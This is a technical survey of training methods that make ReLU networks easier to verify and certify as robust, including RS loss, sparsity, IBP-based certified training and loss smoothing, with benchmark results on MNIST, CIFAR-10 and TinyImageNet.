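Training needs l and u for every neuron at every step. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard, so computing exact bounds would take too long. The proof adds a ReLU after the network's output. Its stability depends on the sign of the output, which is already hard to determine.

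Xiao and colleagues use interval bounds, which require only matrix multiplications and let gradients pass through. For small networks they use their improved intervals, which need so much memory that they cut the CIFAR-10 batch size from 128 to 16. For larger networks they use plain interval bound propagation (IBP).

Both versions overcount unstable neurons but never miss one, so every truly unstable neuron receives the penalty. If training brings the interval count down to 100, at most 100 neurons are truly unstable. However, training also penalizes some neurons that are already stable. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the penalty reduced the average improved-interval count from 290.5 to 105.4 and lowered test accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. In a six-layer network, the plain-interval count fell from 836 to 150, and test accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points.

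But an overcount doesn't guarantee that the penalty will reduce the number of unstable neurons. At ε = 0.2, the small network penalized with plain intervals had 217 unstable neurons according to the exact verifier, more than the 198 in the network without the penalty. With improved intervals, the number was 108.

### Sparsity and pruning

Xiao and colleagues started from adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging perturbed images that a gradient search finds. Before using RS loss, they added three simpler measures:

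- ℓ1 regularization, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and drives many weights toward zero.
- Removal of small weights, which sets weights below 0.001 in absolute value to zero.
- ReLU pruning, which replaces ReLUs that are rarely active on the training images with zero, and those that are rarely inactive with the identity function.

Pruning slightly changes the function that the network computes. The proofs apply to the pruned network, which is the one to use afterwards.

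Sparse weights shorten the verifier's linear constraints and can also stabilize neurons. A first-layer neuron is stable if its input value for the unperturbed image is at least ε‖w‖₁ away from zero, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of its absolute weights. ℓ1 regularization helps if it removes weights that add to ‖w‖₁ but contribute little to that input value. Scaling down the weights and bias together doesn't help, because both sides of the condition shrink by the same factor.

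Adversarial training already favors sparse weights. In a linear network, the worst perturbation changes an output by ε‖w‖₁, so training against it penalizes ‖w‖₁. Xiao and colleagues found that this effect alone was not enough, as their MNIST results at ε = 0.1 show. Each row adds one technique to those above it.

| Training | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons | Average solve time |
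|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

The first row comes from 100 images with a limit of one hour each, and the others from all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds each. Sparsity made by far the largest difference. With ℓ1 regularization and small weights removed, the verifier proved more than four times the share of images with a time limit one-thirtieth as long.

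### Faster proofs or more robust networks

The weight on RS loss sets the trade-off between stable neurons and accuracy. The largest weight that Xiao and colleagues highlight reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without RS loss and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered test accuracy by 1.00 percentage point. The network in the table, for which they chose a smaller weight, was 13 times faster to verify. The speedup was about 8 times at ε = 0.2 and 4 times at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.6 times at ε = 2/255 and 3.7 times at ε = 8/255.

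These speedups cover only the solver's search. Before the search, the verifier computes pre-activation bounds and builds the mixed-integer program. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, this step took 9.6 seconds without RS loss and 5.0 seconds with it. When this step is included, the speedup falls from 13 times to about 3 times. For the six-layer network trained with RS loss, building the program took 157 seconds and solving it took only 0.27 seconds.

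Certified accuracy under a time limit can rise because a network is more robust or because the verifier finishes more often. To separate the two, we can bound the network's true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the lower limit, and the share of images on which neither the verifier nor an attack found an error is the upper limit. In the next table, the networks without RS loss use all three simpler measures.

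| Dataset and ε | True robust accuracy without RS loss | True robust accuracy with RS loss | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | −0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | −0.30 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | −3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% | −10.24 |

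With RS loss, certified accuracy rose in all five cases and the verifier left far fewer images undecided. But in each case the range with RS loss lies inside the range without it, so the results don't show whether true robustness rose or fell.

The last row has the largest gain in certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute it mainly to faster verification. Test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network may well have become easier to verify but less robust.

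### Stability without computed bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, replace the bounds with a direct comparison. They run the network on an image and on a perturbed copy, and call a neuron consistent if its input has the same sign both times. Since counting signs gives no useful gradient, the training loss uses the cosine similarity between each layer's two vectors of pre-activation values. They use a gradient search to look for the perturbation with the lowest consistency, then train the network to raise that consistency. The loss gives smaller layers more weight and includes a separate term to keep the predicted probabilities for the two images similar.

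This penalty doesn't become looser with depth, because it uses no bounds. But it errs by treating unstable neurons as stable. The search finds one perturbation per image, so it misses neurons that switch only for other perturbations. Cosine similarity can also stay close to 1 when a neuron switches. If a layer's values change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the similarity is 0.9998, although one of the two neurons has switched.

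Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The table shows results for their largest network, which has 1.9 million parameters. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training | Stable, ε = 0.2 | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Stable, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
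| TRADES | 17.2% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| RS loss | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Consistency | 68.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| TRADES + consistency | 68.2% | 45.3% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training + consistency | 80.6% | 83.4% | 57.4% | 4.4% |
| RS loss + consistency | 78.9% | 88.5% | 53.8% | 38.9% |

At ε = 0.3, the four networks trained for consistency have between 52% and 57% stable neurons, but their verified share ranges from 0% to 38.9%. Differences in robustness probably don't explain this range, since the networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, at 91% to 92%. The share of stable neurons, like the number of unstable ones, is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. A large network with about half its neurons stable can still have thousands of unstable ones.

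RS loss can do better than its row in the table shows. When Liu and colleagues tested it on a smaller network, about the size of Xiao and colleagues' network, only 1.4% of neurons were stable and 3.9% of images were verified at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues had about 98% stable neurons, counting pruned ones, and verified 80.68% of images. They combined RS loss with sparsity and pruning, tuned its weight for each ε, and used a different verifier.

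More consistency can reduce test accuracy. In the smallest MNIST network, adding consistency training to RS loss raised the verified share at ε = 0.3 from 7.0% to 79.4%, but test accuracy fell from 98.9% to 95.4%. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Liu and colleagues tuned all methods to similar test accuracies. Consistency training still gave the highest verified share, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in the largest network were stable.

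Other methods change the network more directly. Liu and colleagues mention linearity grafting, which replaces unstable neurons with linear ones, and bias shaping, which shifts the biases of unstable neurons during training. Another method uses mixed-integer programs to make a trained network sparser, but this can be slow for large networks. Duong and colleagues point out that after training for stability or replacing neurons, the verifier no longer checks the original network. This matters if the original is already in use.

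### Surrogate models for optimization

A surrogate model is a network that imitates a function that is slow to compute. An optimizer can find the input with the lowest output by encoding the network as the same kind of mixed-integer program that verifiers use. The input set is then the function's whole domain instead of a small box around one image, so almost every neuron is unstable.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, by Calvin Tsay, compares several penalties for this setting, including the average width of the IBP intervals in the hidden layers and the distance to stability. The distance to stability is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. Unlike RS loss, this penalty pulls the nearer bound toward zero with the same strength regardless of the interval's width.

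Another penalty, the LP gap, measures how loose the relaxation is at a training point x. It is the network's output at x minus the lowest output the linear program allows there. There is a gap even though the input is fixed, because the triangle relaxation still lets an unstable neuron's output lie above the ReLU.

Computing the gradient of the LP gap takes little extra computation once the program is solved, because solvers also return a dual variable ν for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint shifts. The derivative of the optimum with respect to a neuron's bias is ν. For one of the neuron's weights, the derivative is ν times the value that the weight multiplies in the solution. This calculation treats l and u as constants, but adding the bound-width penalty roughly accounts for their dependence on the weights.

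The next table shows results for surrogates with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, all with the same small penalty weight. The optimization results are for the two-input Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. Test error is relative to training without a penalty and averaged over three test functions.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 125) | LP gap | Solve time | Relative test error |
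|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 778 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
| RS loss | 124.5 | 741 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 |
| Distance to stability | 101.2 | 12.7 | 492 s | 0.80 |
| Bound width | 99.3 | 8.5 | 470 s | 0.78 |
| LP gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 s | 0.90 |
| Bound width + LP gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2.5 s | 0.89 |

The LP-gap penalty almost eliminated the gap but left every neuron unstable, so the solver still had to split many cases. Combining it with the bound-width penalty left about as many unstable neurons as the bound-width penalty alone, but the tighter relaxation made solving almost 190 times faster. The combination multiplied training time by about 10, compared with 2.5 for the bound-width penalty alone.

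RS loss barely changed the network, leaving 120 neurons unstable even with a weight 100 times larger. Tsay suggests that its gradient is too weak. The likely reason is that tanh is flat at both ends, so the wide intervals over a whole domain produce a gradient close to zero. Verification around single images starts with much narrower intervals, which may be why RS loss worked for Xiao and colleagues.

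Tsay also tested surrogates for deciding which of 50 possible facilities to open when future demand is uncertain. With three hidden layers, strong ℓ1 regularization reduced the solve time from 18 seconds to 0.03, but the prediction loss was more than ten times as high because the network had collapsed to an almost constant function. A weaker ℓ1 penalty gave a prediction loss as low as the bound-width penalty did, but solving took 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.10 for the bound-width penalty. A speedup from regularization is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the same network's accuracy.

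### Adding the penalty to certified training

Xiao and colleagues designed RS loss to work with any training procedure but tested it only with adversarial training. Certified training instead minimizes a loss computed from bounds on the network's output. Shi and colleagues state that RS loss does not improve certified training, citing *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Lee and colleagues instead claim, in their review of earlier work, that adversarial training with RS loss is less effective than other certified defenses. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) also describes directly optimizing a certified loss as more effective than heuristic penalties such as RS loss.

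Xiao and colleagues' own comparison supports the claim that training on computed bounds is more effective than RS loss. On CIFAR-10, they list a certified accuracy of 35.2% for a network trained on computed bounds and 20.3% for one trained with RS loss. Test accuracy was 54.2% and 40.5%, respectively. However, the network trained on computed bounds had a slightly smaller ε (7.65/255 instead of 8/255), and its results cover only 500 images.

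Adding RS loss to certified training might not help for several possible reasons, the simplest being that few unstable neurons remain to be removed. *Certified Training* (2022) introduces SABR, a method that computes bounds on small boxes inside the full input box. The SABR network had about 3 times as many unstable neurons as an IBP-trained network, but a twentieth as many as an adversarially trained one.

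According to Shi and colleagues, IBP training tends to make too many neurons inactive. RS loss could also strengthen this bias, because it rewards inactive neurons as much as active ones and pushes a neuron further down if most of its interval is below zero. Only while ε was increasing, Shi and colleagues added one penalty that balances active and inactive neurons and another that limits box width. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the two together raised average certified accuracy from 32.4% to 34.4%. Each also helped on its own. Penalties on hidden neurons can therefore improve certified training, so the problem is more likely the form of RS loss than the general approach.

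The vanishing gradient of RS loss may also matter here, because IBP intervals are often extremely wide at the start of training. Finally, tighter bounds do not always produce a better network. Lee and colleagues found that training with CROWN-IBP bounds started with a lower loss than IBP training but ended with a higher error, which they attribute to a less smooth loss. The evidence for all these explanations is indirect, because none of the experiments varies RS loss within certified training.

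### What a network loses when fewer neurons can switch

In a classifier, a neuron can be active on the whole box around one image and inactive on the whole box around another. A network whose neurons are all stable on every box can therefore still compute a different affine function for each image. However, its slope can change only between the boxes, and a larger ε leaves less room for those changes.

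For a surrogate model, the input box is the whole domain, so a stable neuron never switches between active and inactive and adds no nonlinearity. Some functions need little nonlinearity, and in the facility problem, a five-layer network with about 19 unstable neurons out of 125 predicted slightly better than one where all 125 were unstable. On the three test functions, however, a bound-width penalty of the same strength raised the average test error of five-layer networks to 11 times the error without a penalty.

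Xiao and colleagues suggest that MNIST networks lose little accuracy because they have more capacity than they need, while a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. Their three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 fit this explanation.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RS loss | 666 | 50.69% | 7.09–31.28% |
| RS loss with plain intervals | 278 | 46.19% | 18.90–26.07% |
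| RS loss with improved intervals | 54 | 40.45% | 20.27–22.74% |

Reducing the number of unstable neurons from 278 to 54 raised certified accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points and lowered test accuracy by 5.7 points. The network with 278 may be more robust, since the upper limit on its robustness is higher. A faster verifier would favor it further, because more of its undecided images could then be proved robust. *Certified Training* similarly concludes that more precise verifiers made it possible to prove robustness with weaker regularization than IBP's.

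## Training on interval bounds and what it does to tightness

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the loosest bounds of the common methods, yet networks trained on IBP bounds are often the easiest to certify. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a five-layer network this way on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, an attack failed on 45.36% of the test images, and a verifier proved robustness for all of these. When they trained the same network with MTL-IBP, which combines attacks with IBP bounds, the attack failed on 55.18% and the verifier proved robustness for 53.81%. The MTL-IBP network is harder to certify completely, but its certified accuracy is higher.

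### The IBP loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct label t and logits y, this is

ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t))

where the sum runs over all wrong labels i. The IBP loss replaces each difference yᵢ − y_t with its IBP upper bound. Because the bounds are sound, no allowed perturbation can cause a higher loss than this. A value below ln 2, or about 0.69, proves robustness for the image, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and every upper bound must be negative.

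Training can lower the IBP loss by increasing the correct logit's lead or by shrinking the box. Suppose two paths from an input x contribute 3x and −x to the correct logit's lead over the wrong one. If x lies within 0.6 of 1, the lead is at least 0.8. IBP adds the absolute values of the two coefficients and gets a lower bound of 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4. If the paths contributed 2x and 0 instead, the network would compute the same function, but the IBP bound would be 0.8. The ordinary loss is the same in both cases, but the IBP loss is lower in the second because the paths don't cancel.

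The gradient favors the same change. If training could adjust each contribution directly, the slope of the IBP bound would be −0.4 with respect to the positive contribution and −1.6 with respect to the negative one. Gradient descent would therefore move the negative contribution toward zero four times as fast as it increased the positive one. In a real network, paths share weights, so training cannot adjust their contributions separately.

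Mao and colleagues prove a more general result for linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. To first order, a gradient-descent step on the difference R(ε) − R(0) never lowers the tightness τ. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

- all inputs lie between −1 and 1
- each entry of |W_L…W₁| is the same fraction τ of the corresponding entry of |W_L|…|W₁|
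- the relative gradient of each entry of |W_L…W₁| is at most c times that of the corresponding entry of |W_L|…|W₁|, where 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c and M is the largest row sum of |W_L…W₁|.

For M = 1, c can be at most 0.28, and for M = 10 at most 0.046. The theorem depends heavily on this last assumption, under which small changes in the weights mostly affect the IBP box and hardly affect the correct one, so shrinking the IBP box raises τ. The theorem also leaves out the gradient of the ordinary loss R(0), which may move the weights in another direction.

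Experiments with ReLU networks support the conclusion more directly. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP training, τ rose with ε until it reached 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed it. The tightening severely reduced standard accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). It also reduced certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005, but increased it for ε of 0.01 and above.

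### Exploding bounds and inactive neurons

Training on the full ε from the start is difficult because an untrained network's bounds are very wide. Shrinking all the weights lowers the IBP loss quickly, but can produce a network that gives every class the same logit. With ten classes, this network has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, for every ε.

Shi and colleagues note that certified training easily diverges or gets stuck in a degenerate solution without a long warmup. The warmup starts at ε = 0, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and gradually raises ε to its target. One earlier method used 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) for warmup. Shi and colleagues added IBP initialization, batch normalization and penalties on hidden neurons, and then needed only 160 epochs in total, 80 of them with rising ε. Their best network reached 34.97% certified accuracy on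 CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 33.38% for the longer method.

They also found that IBP training makes too many neurons inactive. A neuron that is inactive on the whole input box outputs zero and adds no width to later boxes, so switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. Almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training, and as they become stable, far more end up inactive than active, especially after a short warmup. A neuron that is inactive for every image receives no gradient through its ReLU and adds nothing to what the network can compute.

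Batch normalization counters this drift. For each neuron, it subtracts the average input over a batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the average and standard deviation from unperturbed images and apply the same operation to the bounds. Subtracting the average moves the intervals toward zero, so they are less likely to lie entirely below zero. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents training from satisfying a penalty on box width simply by making all the network's values small.

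Earlier work on certified training used batch normalization in only some layers, or not at all. The table shows the effect of adding batch normalization to plain IBP training of CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The figures are averages over five runs, and Shi and colleagues used only IBP for certification.

| Batch normalization | Standard accuracy, 70 epochs | Certified, 70 epochs | Standard accuracy, 160 epochs | Certified, 160 epochs |
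|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.67% | 29.82% | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Convolutional layers only | 38.05% | 28.88% | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| All hidden layers | 41.28% | 30.12% | 46.20% | 32.99% |

Almost all of the gain comes from normalizing the only fully connected hidden layer. This layer has 32,768 inputs per neuron and the largest growth factor in the untrained network, which may explain its large effect.

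### High tightness is not necessary for certification

A verifier checks the network after training, so the training loss does not have to be a sound bound. Many recent methods therefore use IBP less strictly. Mao and colleagues compared five methods on a four-layer convolutional network:

- Adversarial training (PGD) uses only attacks.
- COLT combines adversarial training with bounds tighter than IBP's and trains the network layer by layer.
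- IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on IBP bounds to adversarial training.
- SABR uses an attack to choose a small box inside the full input box, with a radius of λε for some λ below 1, and applies IBP to the small box.
- IBP training applies IBP to the full input box.

| Method | τ, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified | τ, ε = 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
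| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both perturbation sizes, the methods with higher τ have lower standard accuracy. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide, so a stronger verifier can certify robustness without near-exact IBP bounds. But at ε = 8/255, the two methods with a τ of at least 0.95 have the highest certified accuracy.

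The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so differences in verification may explain part of the gaps. Mao and colleagues also varied λ in SABR, which gives a cleaner comparison. On CNN-7 at ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 (ordinary IBP training) improved both standard and certified accuracy until τ fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. In further experiments, τ depended mainly on λε, the size of the small box, and much less on ε itself.

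MTL-IBP instead minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a similar average in its method, AD-CERT, but replaces the adversarial loss with a comparison to a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original images.

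On TinyImageNet, a set of small color images in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Standard accuracy rose as α fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. A small weight on the IBP loss can therefore be enough to make a network verifiable, but training without it can leave a network that is too hard to verify. For each of their adversarially trained teachers, α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

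### Depth and width after training

Before training, extra depth loosens IBP bounds much more than extra width does. To see how much of this difference remains after training, Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on IBP bounds at ε = 2/255. They measured the fraction of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network can fit the IBP loss, regardless of how well it generalizes.

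Certified accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then dropped, even though deeper networks can compute more functions and so might fit better. τ fell rapidly up to 7 layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger regularization, in which training has to remove more cancellation in the deeper networks and so restricts the functions they can learn.

Width had a different effect. Among versions of CNN-7 trained at 0.5 to 16 times the usual width, the wider networks had higher certified accuracy on the training images, though the gains shrank as width grew, and τ gradually declined.

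The next table shows how much training changes the effect of width in a fully connected network with six hidden layers. The results are for MNIST at ε = 0.1, and the approximate τ of an untrained network comes from the formula for random Gaussian weights.

| Neurons per layer | Untrained τ | Trained τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
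| 200 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

Quadrupling the width divides τ by about 64 before training but reduces it by only 8% after training. The wider network's gain of 12 percentage points in certified accuracy outweighs its slightly looser bounds.

The gains on test images are much smaller for CNN-7, which is already wide. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, doubling its width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R, and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. Doubling the width lowered certified accuracy in one setting, from 34.17% to 33.98% with IBP at ε = 8/255, although Mao and colleagues describe the improvement as present in all settings.

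In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared networks of different widths and depths after tuning the training settings for each. A wide CNN-7 gave very good combinations of standard and certified accuracy, but for SABR, more than half of the best combinations came from the standard CNN-7. They allowed only 300 seconds per image for verification, which may have favored smaller networks.

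### Why boxes need more width than points

Mao and colleagues' bottleneck theorem suggests one reason why extra width helps after training. It concerns the linear network described earlier, which compresses d input values into k and then reconstructs them. If a set of images varies along only k directions, k hidden neurons can reconstruct every image exactly. But perturbations can change all d values independently, so the input box extends in directions in which the images do not vary.

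In the earlier example with 100 random directions, even the smallest correct box became about 8 times as wide. With d hidden neurons, the network could copy each value, and neither the smallest correct box nor the IBP box would grow. Keeping boxes small can therefore take far more neurons than reconstructing individual images.

Under the theorem, a narrow layer does not always widen boxes. If the k directions line up with k of the input values, the network can copy those values and neither box grows. The theorem also concerns linear reconstruction, whereas a classifier only has to keep the information that distinguishes the classes. Still, it helps explain why width has opposite effects before and after training. Additional neurons in a random layer add paths that partly cancel, while in a trained layer they let the network carry values separately, along paths that cancel less.

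### Why tighter relaxations often train worse

Training on tighter bounds often leads to lower certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds should restrict the network less. According to Balauca and colleagues, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) found that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimize, because it can jump and is more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

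Balauca and colleagues illustrate the jumps with a network that has one neuron:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a trainable parameter. For w near 0, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP finds it exactly. DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, chooses the slope of its lower line by comparing the two ends of the neuron's interval, [w − 1, w + 1]. For w ≤ 0 it uses a flat line, which gives the correct lower bound of 1. For w > 0 it uses a line with slope 1, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, although the network itself hardly changes.

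If training minimizes this bound starting from w = 0.5, gradient descent lowers w and the bound falls toward 0. The next step may take w below zero, where the bound jumps to 1 and its gradient is zero, so training gets stuck there. The loss of a real network combines the effects of many such jumps.

High sensitivity means, roughly, that the loss has many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a three-layer network along one direction in weight space. Only the IBP loss was smooth. The CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly losses had jumps and were very sensitive to small changes.

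### Smoothing the loss

Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of those weights, each with Gaussian noise added. In the one-neuron example, about half of the noisy copies fall on each side of w = 0, so the averaged bound changes gradually where the original bound jumps. Balauca and colleagues prove that, unless the original loss grows extremely fast, the smoothed loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere. Smoothing also makes local minima shallower.

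On the three-layer network, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat. Computing the average loss over the noise exactly would take too much computation, so Balauca and colleagues approximate it in two ways. PGPE evaluates the loss at many random changes to the weights and estimates the best direction from the results, without computing gradients. RGS averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which makes it up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

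The table compares certified accuracy for ordinary gradient training and PGPE on the three-layer network.

| Training bounds | MNIST, ε = 0.1, gradient | PGPE | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, gradient | PGPE | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, gradient | PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 37.69% | 34.09% | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 35.75% | 37.51% | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

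IBP is best in all three cases with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly is best in all three with PGPE, which supports the view that the difficulty lies in minimizing the loss. At ε = 8/255, however, PGPE lowers certified accuracy for all three bounding methods, and DeepPoly is best only because IBP's accuracy falls further. IBP with ordinary gradients still has the highest certified accuracy at that ε. PGPE estimates the gradient from a few hundred samples, far fewer than the network has weights, so it can miss useful directions.

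RGS allowed Balauca and colleagues to train larger networks, but only for small perturbations did it clearly improve on the best existing methods. On a five-layer network with 281,000 parameters at ε = 2/255, the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| SABR | 66.73% | 52.11% |
| DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% |
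| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |

Here DeepPoly beats IBP by almost 8 percentage points even without smoothing, so tighter relaxations do not always train worse. Kaulen and colleagues also found this at ε = 2/255, where their carefully tuned CROWN-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 60.94%, compared with 55.99% for IBP. The best settings kept a substantial weight on the CROWN-IBP bounds until the end of training. At ε = 8/255, the best settings switched almost entirely to IBP bounds, and IBP again had the higher certified accuracy. The paradox therefore depends on the perturbation size, the network and the tuning.

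With RGS, a wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34%, a higher result than that of an IBP-trained CNN-7 with 17.2 million parameters. Balauca and colleagues could not apply RGS to CNN-7 because computing DeepPoly bounds for that network at every training step would take too long.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Most of the best results for ReLU networks still come from methods that combine attacks with IBP. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 65.08% at ε = 2/255 and 35.84% at ε = 8/255. An MTL-IBP network from the 2026 competition reached 66.04% at ε = 2/255. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, Kaulen and colleagues used MTL-IBP to obtain a certified accuracy of 30.67% and a standard accuracy of 39.75%.

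Apart from the competition network, these results all use CNN-7, which has about 17 million parameters for these images. CNN-7 is roughly an eighth the size of VGG-16, the largest network on which a tool proved a property in the competition.

Progress has been much slower for larger perturbations. At ε = 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% certified accuracy with plain IBP training, only half a percentage point below AD-CERT. SortNet reaches 40.39%, but it is not a ReLU network. Its design ensures that the outputs never change by more than the inputs do, so bounds based on this property cannot grow with depth. At ε = 2/255, however, SortNet reaches only 56.94%.

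Small differences between the best methods mean little, because Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. They also point out that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, the combinations of standard and certified accuracy on the test set were almost always worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

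Comparisons between methods also depend on their settings. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-DIST, which trains a network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its class probabilities. De Palma's CC-DIST network had a certified accuracy of 64.60% at ε = 2/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80%.

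The next table compares the AD-CERT networks with their adversarially trained teachers. "Under attack" is the share of images on which a strong set of attacks failed, which is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

| Images and ε | Teacher: standard | Teacher: under attack | AD-CERT: standard | AD-CERT: under attack | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
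| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy is 14.1 percentage points below standard accuracy. Successful attacks account for 10.8 points of that gap, so loose bounds and timeouts can account for at most 3.3. At ε = 8/255, they account for at most 0.9 of 17.9 points. Making these networks verifiable lowers standard accuracy by more, to 9.5 points below the teacher's at ε = 2/255 and 19.9 points below it at ε = 8/255.
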